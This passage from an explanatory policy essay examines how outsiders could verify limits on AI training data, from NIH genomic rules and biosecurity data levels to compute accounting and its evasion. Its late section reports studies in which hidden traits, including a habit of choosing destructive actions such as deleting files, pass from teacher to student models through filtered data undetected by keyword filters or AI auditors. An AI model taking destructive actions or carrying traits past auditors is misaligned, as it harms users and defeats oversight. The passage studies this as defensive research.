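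Signed records also cover only the machines and software that produce them. As Petrie and Aarne acknowledge, a TEE makes a record harder to falsify but does not stop a developer from running other software. This is less of a problem for a buyer who insists on a valid record for the exact model on sale, because a model trained elsewhere would not have one. But a verifier who wants to know whether the developer has trained any model on forbidden data could miss training done on machines that do not sign records.

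Unsigned machines can also affect a model that has a valid record. As in the medical records example, a developer could train one model on forbidden data, this time on ordinary chips, and then train a second on the first model's outputs under full attestation. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that flexHEGs have limited visibility into where their inputs come from. They would partly address the problem with compute accounting, which uses receipts to show that declared work fills the whole capacity of the known chips, and with inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence to find undeclared chips.

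## Biological data under access agreements and exclusion rules

Data owners can control who gets their data instead of checking how a developer trained a model. A developer that has never had a copy of a dataset cannot have trained on it, although it may have trained on something derived from it. Biologists already work under such controls because some of their data describes patients and research volunteers, and some could help a malicious person make a virus more dangerous.

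### Human genomes and the NIH

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) restricts access to genetic data from study participants. Scientists must request the data, and a committee of NIH staff decides whether to approve each request. NIH's published agreement is between the scientist, the scientist's institution, and NIH, with a "signing official" acting for the institution. The scientist may use the data only in ways that the participants' consent allows. Since 25 January 2025, users have also had to meet NIST SP 800-171, a federal security standard for sensitive information, according to University of Delaware's *Important Update to NIH Genomic Data Sharing Policy* (2025).

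In March 2025 the agency applied these rules to generative AI. NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) classes a model trained on the controlled data, along with the model's weights, as a "data derivative". Scientists may train such a model if NIH has approved that use, but may share it only with collaborators NIH has also approved. They may not keep the model after the project closes, though they can ask NIH to renew the project. Pasting the data into a public chatbot breaks the agreement.

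Courts in London and Munich reached different conclusions about whether a model's weights contain copies of its training data. NIH doesn't have to settle that question, because its users have agreed by contract to treat the weights like the data, whether or not the model memorised anything. These rules are provisional. NIH's *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) asked for advice on limiting leaks, and that December the agency proposed a broader policy on controlled-access data (NIH, 2025).

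Access lasts one year, after which the scientist must renew the project or close it. When the project closes, the institution has to destroy every copy of the data and everything derived from it, and its signing official confirms this, according to the agreement's clauses in Law Insider's *Common use of Non-Transferability Clause in Contracts*. A scientist who neither renews nor closes the project may lose all current access to NIH data. NIH can also bar the scientist and the project's staff and collaborators from making new requests for as long as it chooses. Repeated violations can lead to measures against the institution, according to Law Insider's *Requester and Approved User Responsibilities*. These penalties would worry a geneticist whose career depends on the data, but might not deter a company that needs the data only once.

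The rules are weakest at detecting violations because the institution reports on itself, as did the companies that had to delete models under FTC orders. The clauses require it to confirm that the model is gone, but they don't require an inspection. NIH does know everyone it has approved, so it could question them if a suspicious model appeared. It could also give each user a random 95% of the records. The withheld records would provide the comparison set that membership inference usually lacks, although researchers would have slightly less data.

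### Secure research environments

Under the NIH agreement, approved users can store copies at their own institutions. Secure research environments, also known as trusted research environments, instead keep the data in one place. Approved users send their code to the data, and only results that have passed a check can leave. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) cites examples such as OpenSAFELY, which researchers use to analyse English health records, and the National COVID Cohort Collaborative in the United States. Computers in these environments accept no connections from the internet, and users can install only approved software. Some environments also publish a log of every job that ran on the real data.

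In most methods for checking a training run, such as Training Witnesses, the developer controls the machine that produces the record. In a secure research environment, the data's custodian runs the machine and keeps the log. If a user trains a model there from random weights, and the custodian controls what the user brings in, the custodian can list every file the run read. This answers the completeness question for that run without replay or cryptography.

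The difficulty comes when the user wants to take the model away. A person checking a table of averages can see whether a row describes so few patients that a reader could identify one of them, but nobody can check a model's weights this way. A model with a billion weights, stored as 16-bit numbers, takes up about 2 gigabytes. A human genome has about 3 billion letters, each one of four, so at 2 bits per letter it takes up about 0.75 gigabytes, and the model's file has room for two whole genomes. The model may not store any, but language models have memorised entire novels, and a checker can't rule it out by looking at the weights.

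Exporting a trained model also exports data. For models trained on the most hazardous data, Bloomfield and colleagues would bar the export of raw weights and add measures against extracting the training data. Users could still query the model inside the environment, but someone would have to screen its answers. Large training runs would also need special computing clusters or help from a big cloud company. The existing environments have worked for data analysis but are unproven for training at that scale.

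### What Evo 2 left out

When data is already public, a developer can only choose to leave it out, and outsiders have to decide whether to believe that it did. Evo 2, a model of DNA from the nonprofit Arc Institute and Nvidia, is a good test case because the institute released its weights, code and training data. According to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025), the developers trained it on more than 9.3 trillion bases, the letters of DNA, and left out pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms. The training data still included phages, viruses that infect bacteria.

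An outsider can first search the data for the missing viruses. Arc Institute's *OpenGenome2* page offers a version with the processed sequences used for pretraining. It lists 34 billion tokens from a database of viral sequences, about 1.8% of the data for the first stage of training, but does not mention the exclusion. Biologists are better equipped for this search than publishers because standard tools such as BLAST find sequences that resemble a known virus even if many letters differ, which a hash search cannot do. But they can miss a virus that resembles nothing in the reference collection.

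The search cannot show that the released data is the data the developers used. The announcement gives 9.3 trillion bases and the dataset's page gives 8.8 trillion. The figures may differ because training software can use the same sequence more than once. The page also contains mistakes. For example, it lists animal genomes as 104% of the data for the second stage, though its token counts put the share at about 57%. These discrepancies don't suggest that the exclusion claim is false, but only a replay of the training could show that the released data produced the weights. A full replay would occupy more than 2,000 Nvidia H100 processors for several months.

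Outsiders can also test the model's behaviour. When users asked Evo 2 for the excluded viruses, it produced only random DNA, according to BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year*. *ViroBench* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models predict the next base in real viral genomes. Guessing uniformly among the four DNA letters gives a loss of 2 bits per base. Evo 2's largest version had a median loss of about 1.823 bits on viruses that infect humans and other primates, which corresponds to giving the right letter a probability of about 28% instead of 25%. That is only slightly better than guessing, although Ye and colleagues call the figure relatively low.

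Ye and colleagues' other tests suggest the opposite. These tests measured how well models could identify a virus's place in the family tree and the kind of host it infects. Scores run from 0 to 100 and give rare and common categories equal weight. The table shows results for virus groups that the classifiers were not trained on.

| Model | Viruses in its pretraining data | Family tree | Host |
|---|---|---|---|
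| LucaVirus | Many kinds | 75.9 | 84.6 |
| Evo 2, 40 billion weights | Phages | 58.5 | 81.3 |
| AIDO.DNA, 7 billion weights | None | 69.9 | 80.7 |
| Genos, 10 billion weights | None | 18.1 | 56.5 |
| A small network with no pretraining | None | 34.7 | 69.3 |

A verifier who saw only the scores would probably accuse AIDO.DNA's developers of using viral data. The scores came partly from the test itself, because Ye and colleagues trained a small classifier on labelled viruses for each model. They also suggest that AIDO.DNA learned from the remnants of ancient viruses in other organisms' genomes. Evo 2's training data includes animal genomes too, so leaving out viruses does not remove every viral sequence.

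Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained protein models with and without viral proteins in the data, then compared the models' predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements. For the largest model, with 3 billion weights, leaving out viral proteins lowered the average correlation by 0.124 across 31 viral tests and left results on 186 other tests essentially unchanged. Models with 150 million weights or fewer showed no significant drop on the viral tests. One family of viruses accounted for most of the loss, and some families showed almost none. So a verifier would need a reference model trained on data that includes viral proteins, and would have to test virus families for which leaving out the data makes a measurable difference.

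Later training on the excluded data can undo an exclusion. The claim about Evo 2 therefore applies only to particular weight files, which a verifier can identify by their hashes, and not to versions others make from them. Arc Institute's *Evo 2* reports more than 100,000 downloads of the models from Hugging Face.

### Filtering dangerous text

Biologists have catalogues of known viruses, but nobody has a complete catalogue of dangerous documents, so a developer who wants to exclude those documents has to build a filter. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes such a filter for text related to biological threats. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject, and software flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms. In one version, a small classifier then reviewed the flagged documents and cleared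 those it classified as harmless.

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. The stricter filter, which used only the word list, removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of those in a shorter final stage. Adding the classifier cleared nearly half of the documents flagged in the final stage, which lowered the share removed there to 4.96%. They chose to remove too much rather than too little. Running the classifier took under 1% of the computing used for training.

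The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge but much worse on questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. They scored near chance on those questions when they weren't given a list of possible answers. They also withstood more than ten times as much later training on dangerous text as models with other safeguards, though only up to a point. They could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

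On the original four-choice test, always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. A verifier might therefore think a model knows the subject even if it never trained on the relevant documents. O'Brien and colleagues dropped every question that three other models could answer from the choices alone, and made a second version of the test without choices.

A developer that filters its training data can claim that it ran a stated filter on a stated collection, or that no dangerous text remains. An outsider who has the filter and the collection can check the first claim by running the filter again, and O'Brien and colleagues published their code, models and training data. The second claim depends on what the filter missed. Hausenloy and colleagues propose markers for hazardous documents, which would make filtering exact, but only where the publisher had added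 one. In August 2025 O'Brien and colleagues found that several commercial developers had mentioned filtering pretraining data for harmful content, but none had given precise details of what it removed, how much, or how it tested the result.

### Graded levels for new data

*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules that would apply before biological data reaches AI developers. The proposal sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), according to what an AI model could learn from it. According to the paper, it resulted from an appeal to prevent harmful uses of biological AI, which more than 100 scientists endorsed after a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering.

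| Level | What a model could learn | Who may use the data |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | Anyone |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect complex organisms | Users under managed access, with logs and download limits |
| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range, in viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Users with accredited identities |
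| BDL-3 | Traits such as transmissibility, in viruses likely to infect humans | Users with approval for a specific use, in a secure research environment |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than known ones | Users who pass screening in advance, under the strictest controls |

The genomes that Evo 2's developers left out would fall mostly under BDL-1, the lowest restricted level. But the proposed rules cover only newly created data, so they would not restrict viral genomes that are already public.

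An independent Pathogen Data Board, created by Congress, would write the classification rules. Before collecting data, the lead scientist would assign the data a level, and an institutional or regional committee would review the decision by a fixed deadline. The board itself would review the most worrying types of experiment, and scientists could appeal to an independent body. The rules would apply to private companies too. Bloomfield and colleagues think that NIH, which funds much of the research it oversees, is not neutral enough to be the permanent regulator, but that it could issue a first version of the rules if Congress is slow.

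Checking compliance would rely mainly on access records. Data providers would keep signed logs of who read or changed each dataset and watch for unusual behaviour, such as a large download just before someone leaves a job. They could also plant decoys, such as a protein that could not fold correctly, which no legitimate project should need. Like a website's server logs, these methods can show who accessed the data but not whether they trained a model on it. At BDL-3 and BDL-4, training could take place inside a secure research environment, where the custodian could observe it. The rules would be weakest at the first step, because a committee can review only the experiments that scientists report.

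### Why access to new data is easier to verify

Suppose a laboratory produces a new BDL-3 dataset, keeps it in a secure research environment, and approves three outside teams to use it there. To find out which models were trained on the data, a verifier can question the laboratory and the three teams and read the access log. If the log is complete and nobody has stolen the data, the verifier can rule out every other developer without inspecting their computers. By contrast, OpenGenome2 has been downloaded more than 48,000 times, so a verifier cannot question everyone who has a copy.

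Access is easier to verify than use when the data is new, few people hold it and nobody has copied it elsewhere. The NIH data meets these conditions only partly, since NIH knows who received it but has less control over copies at their institutions. This advantage would also shrink if another laboratory repeated the experiment, or if a model trained on the data left the environment. If an approved team received a copy, the verifier would still have to check how the team used it.

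### Objections from open science

Bloomfield and colleagues accept that open data speeds up science and that governments should be wary of restricting it. A stronger objection is that access controls could slow the response to an emergency. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a University of Virginia post that otherwise praises the proposal, raises the question of how the levels would have worked in the first weeks of the pandemic. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on data about pathogens causing a significant and ongoing outbreak, but this may not help early enough. Scientists published the first genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020, before the World Health Organization declared an emergency, and a committee might not yet have known that the exemption applied.

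Researchers also have reason to fear delay, since NIH committees can take months over a request. Scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary and are hard or impossible to appeal. The proposal would guarantee response times, allow appeals and provide a simple classification tool. Congress would fund a shared secure research environment for small laboratories that could not afford their own. These remedies are sensible, but nobody has yet committed the money and staff they need. Supporters also argue that most data should stay open, and that controls on a narrow set could make it safer to release models openly, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026).

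A narrow set may not be enough. The levels are based on the assumption that a model needs data on dangerous traits to learn about them, but Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. AIDO.DNA's scores in the virus tests are another reason for doubt. Jaime Yassif of NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, calls it an open question whether controls can focus on human pathogens or must cover broader biological data. Broader controls would cover data that thousands of laboratories already hold, so verifiers could no longer rule anyone out by checking who has access.

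## Why a limit on data is harder to verify than a limit on computing power

Access controls suit new biological data because few people hold it. Most of the data that governments might want to restrict is already widely held, so a treaty would have to limit its use. Rival states might sign a compute clause, which forbids any training run above a set amount of computation, or a data clause, which forbids training any model on a named body of data. Both would govern work that developers do on their own premises, but a verifier would have a much better chance of checking the compute clause.

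### Chips and files

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, name four properties that make computing power a good target for rules. Outsiders can detect it, owners can exclude other users, verifiers can measure it, and a few companies control its supply. The paper rates computing power high on all four, but data only medium on exclusion and measurement and low on detection and concentration of supply. Hausenloy and colleagues favour rules on data but describe much the same obstacles. Data is non-rival, meaning one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else. It is also easy to copy and conceal, increasingly synthetic, and often impossible to keep others from using.

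| | Computing power | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling | An ordinary hard drive can hold it, and encryption can disguise it |
| Exclusion | Whoever holds a chip can disconnect other users, and two people cannot use the same capacity at once | Owners can protect unpublished data, but after a leak anyone can copy it |
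| Measurement | A verifier can count chips and look up their speed | A verifier can count tokens, but the count does not show what they contain |
| Supply | In 2020 one company, TSMC, had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips | Anyone can write text, take photographs or generate data with a model |

Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may never find out, whereas the owner of a stolen chip can see that it is missing. An owner who notices a hacker in their cluster can shut them out, but nobody can recall a leaked dataset. Sastry and colleagues compare controls on information with the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm.

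A verifier starts from a much better position with chips than with data, because the equipment for a large training run is expensive, specialised and hard to move. A state could still make computing power harder to find by putting a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, or by spreading one training run over many smaller sites.

### A restricted set inside a large run

Suppose a developer trains a model with 200 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens, about the size of Llama 3's training set. At four bytes per token, the corpus takes up 60 terabytes, which fits on thirty 2-terabyte drives. The drives would cost about $2,700 in total, at the price of about $90 each that Baker and colleagues use in their estimates. The restricted set is 100 million tokens, or roughly 1,000 books. It takes up 0.4 gigabytes, so a cheap memory stick could hold dozens of copies.

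By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token. The run therefore needs

6 × 200 billion weights × 15 trillion tokens = 1.8 × 10^25 operations

Ten thousand chips, each sustaining 5 × 10^14 operations per second (about half the peak speed of an H100), would finish the training run in 1,000 hours, or six weeks. The restricted set makes up 0.0007% of the tokens, so the cluster would process it in 24 seconds.

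Suppose the verifier can measure the cluster's total computation to within 1%, which would be very good. That 1% is ten hours of work, or 150 billion tokens, so the developer could train on the restricted set 1,500 times within the margin of error.

The same error does little harm to the compute clause. To use twice a limit of 1.8 × 10^25 operations, a developer would have to hide another 1,000 hours of work by 10,000 chips, which is 100 times the error. The developer could exceed the limit by 1% undetected, but it would gain very little because, as Baker and colleagues point out, small differences in training computation tend to mean small differences in performance.

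A single pass over the restricted set in the middle of a long run might not teach the model much either, since one exposure had only a slight effect in Banaei and colleagues' experiment. A developer that wanted the model to learn the set would probably fine-tune on it repeatedly, which takes far less equipment than pretraining. Ten passes with a model of 7 billion weights take about 4.2 × 10^19 operations, or roughly a day on one chip. Several American proposals set their regulatory threshold at 10^26 operations, about 2.4 million times as many.

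### Compute accounting

The 1% error in the example is optimistic for compute accounting. Under Baker and colleagues' plan for it, developers would confidentially declare their large jobs. The verifier would check, partly by replay, that the jobs ran as described, and would then check that together they account for the full capacity of the known chips.

An electricity meter can show how many hours a chip was running. It is much harder to tell how many operations the chip carried out, because chips use anything from under 1% to about 90% of their peak speed, depending on the job and the software. One method assumes an efficiency, u, and converts the declared operations into chip-hours:

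chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × u)

In the example, each chip has a peak of about 3.6 × 10^18 operations per hour. If u is 50%, the declared run accounts for 10 million chip-hours, exactly what the cluster supplied. But if the developer's engineers had reached 55% without telling anyone, the run would have taken only 9.1 million. The declared figures would still add up, but the developer would have about 910,000 chip-hours left over, enough to train on another 1.5 trillion tokens.

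The verifier could assume a higher efficiency to be safe, but this would make some honest developers look suspicious. A developer that reached only 40% would need 12.5 million chip-hours for the same run. Even if the verifier assumed 50%, a fifth of that time would look like hidden work. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help slower developers reach the assumed efficiency, perhaps with compensation.

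Another method estimates the number of operations from the power the chips draw, but the energy needed per operation varies with the type of arithmetic, the cooling and the wear on the chip. The time of day can also matter. Meta's throughput rose and fell by 1% to 2% over the day while it trained Llama 3. A verifier could also check whether power use over time matches what the declared job should produce. Developers might try to defeat any of these methods by declaring work they never did, for example by adding pointless calculations to the submitted code or counting nearly identical jobs twice.

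Baker and colleagues therefore recommend such sensors mainly for agreements that can tolerate a relatively small undeclared share of computing, as a limit on computing power usually can.

Compute accounting covers only the chips that the verifier knows about. To rule out hidden clusters, Baker and colleagues propose following random samples of chips from the factory until their destruction. This is feasible because few factories make them, although chips already sold would be harder to trace. A verifier could not track data this way, because people can copy a file without going to a supplier.

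### Six layers of verification

Compute accounting is one part of a larger design. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check compliance, which they call layers, three using devices and three relying on people. The table compares how each would deal with a large undeclared run and with one day of fine-tuning on one chip.

| Layer | How it works | A large undeclared run | A day of fine-tuning on one chip |
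|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips sign records of the jobs they run | The records would show it | The records would show it, if that chip has the feature |
| Network taps | Devices log samples of the data passing between chips | The traffic would not match the declared jobs | Visible only if a tap covers that chip's own connections |
| Power and other sensors | Verifiers compare the chips' physical activity with the declared work | The totals would not add up | Lost in the margin of error |
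| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations safely, perhaps for a reward | Hundreds of people might know | One or two people might know |
| Staff interviews | Verifiers look for inconsistent answers | Many people would have to lie convincingly | One or two people would have to lie |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Purchases, construction and staff could all reveal it | An agency would need a source close to the team |

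The published credits for GPT-4 list 287 contributors, those for Llama 3 list 529 and those for Gemini 1,254. To hide a project of that size, a state would have to keep many people quiet. Baker and colleagues expect this safeguard to weaken as AI takes over more of the engineering.

The compute clause is not easy to verify today. When Baker and colleagues published their analysis in July 2025, many of the technical parts did not exist or lacked serious testing. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner, but it is unclear how well they would work against a small, loyal team. The remaining work is mostly engineering, and the verifier can accept some error.

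### What the data clause adds

Baker and colleagues break verification into four tasks. The verifier has to confirm that declared jobs took place as described, that they comply with the rules, that known clusters ran no undeclared jobs, and that there are no hidden clusters. A cap on the computing power a state may own requires only the last task.

A limit on computing power restricts what developers do with their chips. A developer could evade it by splitting one forbidden run into two permitted ones, with the second starting from the weights that the first produced, so the verifier has to know where each large run's starting weights came from. The verifier can ignore jobs that are tiny compared with the limit, as long as they do not add up to something large, and does not need to know what the training data contains.

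A data clause requires all four tasks, and no job is small enough to ignore safely. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to uses of thousands of chips over several months. They say that a rule covering 90% of a leading model's training data would fall within that scope, but that a rule covering all of it might not, because a developer could break it with a small amount of computing.

The verifier also has to cover every stage of training. The restricted set might enter during pretraining, during fine-tuning, or through the material the developer uses to build reinforcement learning tasks. If the developer started from someone else's model, the verifier needs that model's training history too. After release, anyone with the weights can fine-tune them on the restricted set. A clause that covers only training would also allow a developer to put restricted documents into the prompt of a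 finished model, which can use the information without any change to its weights.

Inspectors would also have to consider machines of every size. Baker and colleagues calculate that 100 high-end gaming cards have about as much computing power as 33 H100 chips. Three such cards could do roughly as much calculation as the single chip in the fine-tuning example, if the model fits in their memory. To check the data clause fully, inspectors would need to know what ordinary people's computers were doing, which few governments would accept.

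The small size of the restricted set is much less of a problem within a corpus that the developer has declared. Suppose every document is 1,000 tokens long, so the corpus has 15 billion documents, of which 100,000 are restricted. A verifier who examined about 450,000 documents chosen at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one restricted document. Software could do that quickly, but a developer that knew about the check would leave the restricted documents out of the declared corpus or disguise them.

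Baker and colleagues warn that developers could disguise biological sequences, for example. A verifier could borrow a method from codebreaking and check whether tokens appear about as often as they should in the kind of data the developer claims to have used. The verifier could also have a capable model read the data and flag anything odd. Both methods could produce false alarms, because unusual dialects and new kinds of synthetic data would also look odd.

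### Data made from other data

The developer can also turn the restricted set into derived data that contains none of the original text. For example, it could use a model to rewrite each of the 1,000 restricted books as questions and answers. Another model trained on those might learn most of the same facts.

The rewriting is inference, the ordinary use of a finished model, so a verifier who monitored only training runs would miss it. Developers run a great deal of inference. Google estimated that it accounted for 60% of the energy used by its machine learning in 2019, 2020 and 2021. A developer could also do the rewriting in another country, or hire a contractor who did not disclose the source.

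It is hard to decide how far a limit on data should reach. If it covers only exact copies, a developer can evade it by paraphrasing. If it also covers the outputs of any model trained on the restricted data, the verifier needs the training history of every model whose writing appears in the corpus, and a web crawl contains text from chatbots that nobody has identified. If it covers anything influenced by the restricted data, it would eventually cover scientists' later papers and textbooks.

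Hausenloy and colleagues argue that a model that lacks a dangerous capability because of regulation cannot generate data that teaches that capability to other models. This argument applies only to models covered by the rules. They also say that because developers usually add safeguards after pretraining, an unreleased version of a model may be able to write what the released version refuses to write. The developer could use the unreleased version to generate training data for the next model.

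### Traits that pass through filtered data

Paraphrases at least contain the facts a model learns from them, but a model can also pick up a trait from data with no visible connection to it. Cloud and colleagues showed this in experiments in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure.

1. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, for example.
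2. They ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
3. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. They fine-tune a "student" model on what is left, without showing it the instruction about cats.
5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal, and it sometimes says cats far more often than before.

A verifier who read the student's training data would see only numbers. Nief and colleagues cite other work that traces the transfer to places where the teacher's number differs from the one the student would have produced. Each difference is harmless, but together they push the student's weights towards the teacher's. Transfer occurs mainly when teacher and student are built on the same base model.

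Nief and colleagues also found that the effect is fragile in models with public weights. It appeared when they used LoRA but not when they fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing text that tells a model what it is. In one test, the share of answers naming wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% when the student had the same system prompt as in training, but was 12.9% without the prompt. OpenAI's models showed the effect reliably in the original experiments, but Nief and colleagues could not test their explanation there because OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning works.

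Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) found a large effect in a different setting in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*. They gave a teacher model a habit of choosing destructive actions, such as deleting a file when it could have archived it. They then had the teacher work through safe tasks and removed every example that mentioned a destructive action. A student model trained on the remaining examples chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of ambiguous cases, compared with 1.2% for the original model. Neither keyword filters nor an AI auditor prevented the transfer.

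Results ranged from 8.8% to 59.8% across training runs. Dang and colleagues used only LoRA, so their experiments do not show whether the habit would persist under full fine-tuning. However, the average rose in all five teacher-student pairings, including one between models from different companies.

Hidden traits may still leave statistical traces. Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, converted a dataset's answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, subtracted the corresponding numbers for clean answers, and looked for the topic closest to the difference. On a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, the method scored 0.83 when they knew which teacher model had written the data and 0.46 when they did not. An inspector would therefore do much better with a full record of where the data came from, but a dishonest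 developer would withhold it.

These experiments show that even a complete inspection of a dataset's visible content would not establish which models had influenced it. However, they concern preferences and habits, and they don't show that a student model can learn the contents of a restricted library from lists of numbers. Paraphrased text is a much more plausible way to pass on factual knowledge.

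### The case for limits on data

Training on any token takes some computation, which suggests that a good enough system for monitoring computing power would monitor data as well. If every AI chip recorded which files it processed, the verifier could search the records for the restricted set. Baker and colleagues include rules on data in their framework for this reason. They estimate that storing what a large model processes would add only about 0.01% to the cost of processing it. They think records from chips and network taps might also make it possible to verify rules on small-scale use of leading models, which the other layers probably could not do.

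A limit on data is harder to verify than a limit on computing power because it requires more complete and detailed records. To check a limit on computing power, a verifier could use totals, such as those in the chip receipts that Petrie and colleagues propose. A limit on data requires a record from every chip on which someone could fine-tune a model, along with access to the files behind each record. However, Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale computing out of such rules, partly to protect privacy. Even complete records of fine-tuning would not show that a set of quiz questions came from a restricted book, unless they also covered the computing job that generated the questions.

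The governments could narrow the data clause to models trained above some amount of computation. The verifier could then concentrate on the records of large runs and on later changes to those models' weights. Developers could still train small models on the restricted set, which might be acceptable if the governments were mainly worried about the strongest systems.

A stronger objection is that a limit on computing power may be easy to verify and still fail to limit what models can do, because developers need less computation for the same result as algorithms improve. If the requirement halves every year, then three years after a treaty is signed, a developer could use 10^26 operations to train a model that would have taken 8 × 10^26 at signing. Hausenloy and colleagues say that governments would have to keep lowering their thresholds. Baker and colleagues accept that no fixed limit is likely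 to work indefinitely, and see verification mainly as a way to gain time to prepare defences.

*Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) argues that regulators should pay more attention to data, because small models trained on specific enough data can match large ones. On one test of finding objects in images, a model with 170 million weights scored 81.7, while a general model with 3 billion scored 73.4. On another image benchmark, researchers raised accuracy from 81.8% to 84.4% in under a year while cutting computation by 42%. The paper also notes that the American and European thresholds for computing power differ by a factor of ten, and that none of the large models it lists reached the American one.

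There is a good case that computing power is a poor measure of what a model can do in a narrow field. Hausenloy and colleagues add that a rule on data can address the source of a dangerous ability by keeping harmful material out of training. But if small models are dangerous with the right data, the rule has to cover them. Small training jobs are the hardest to detect, so this reason for regulating data also makes the rule harder to verify.

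Data may become easier to control if it becomes scarcer. Hausenloy and colleagues cite estimates that developers could run out of suitable public text between 2026 and 2032. Developers would then depend more on a few owners of unpublished data, who could refuse to supply it or keep records of who received it. However, Hausenloy and colleagues warn that developers may turn to synthetic data, which they can generate in secret.

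Thakur and Hausenloy (2025) argue in *Opportunities and Challenges of Frontier Data Governance with Synthetic Data* that synthetic data could weaken limits on both computing power and data. A developer might use a great deal of computation to generate excellent training examples, then train on them in a run below the computing limit. A treaty could close this gap by also counting the computation used to generate the examples, and compute accounting could help check the total. But counting operations would not show whether the model that generated the examples had been trained on the restricted data.
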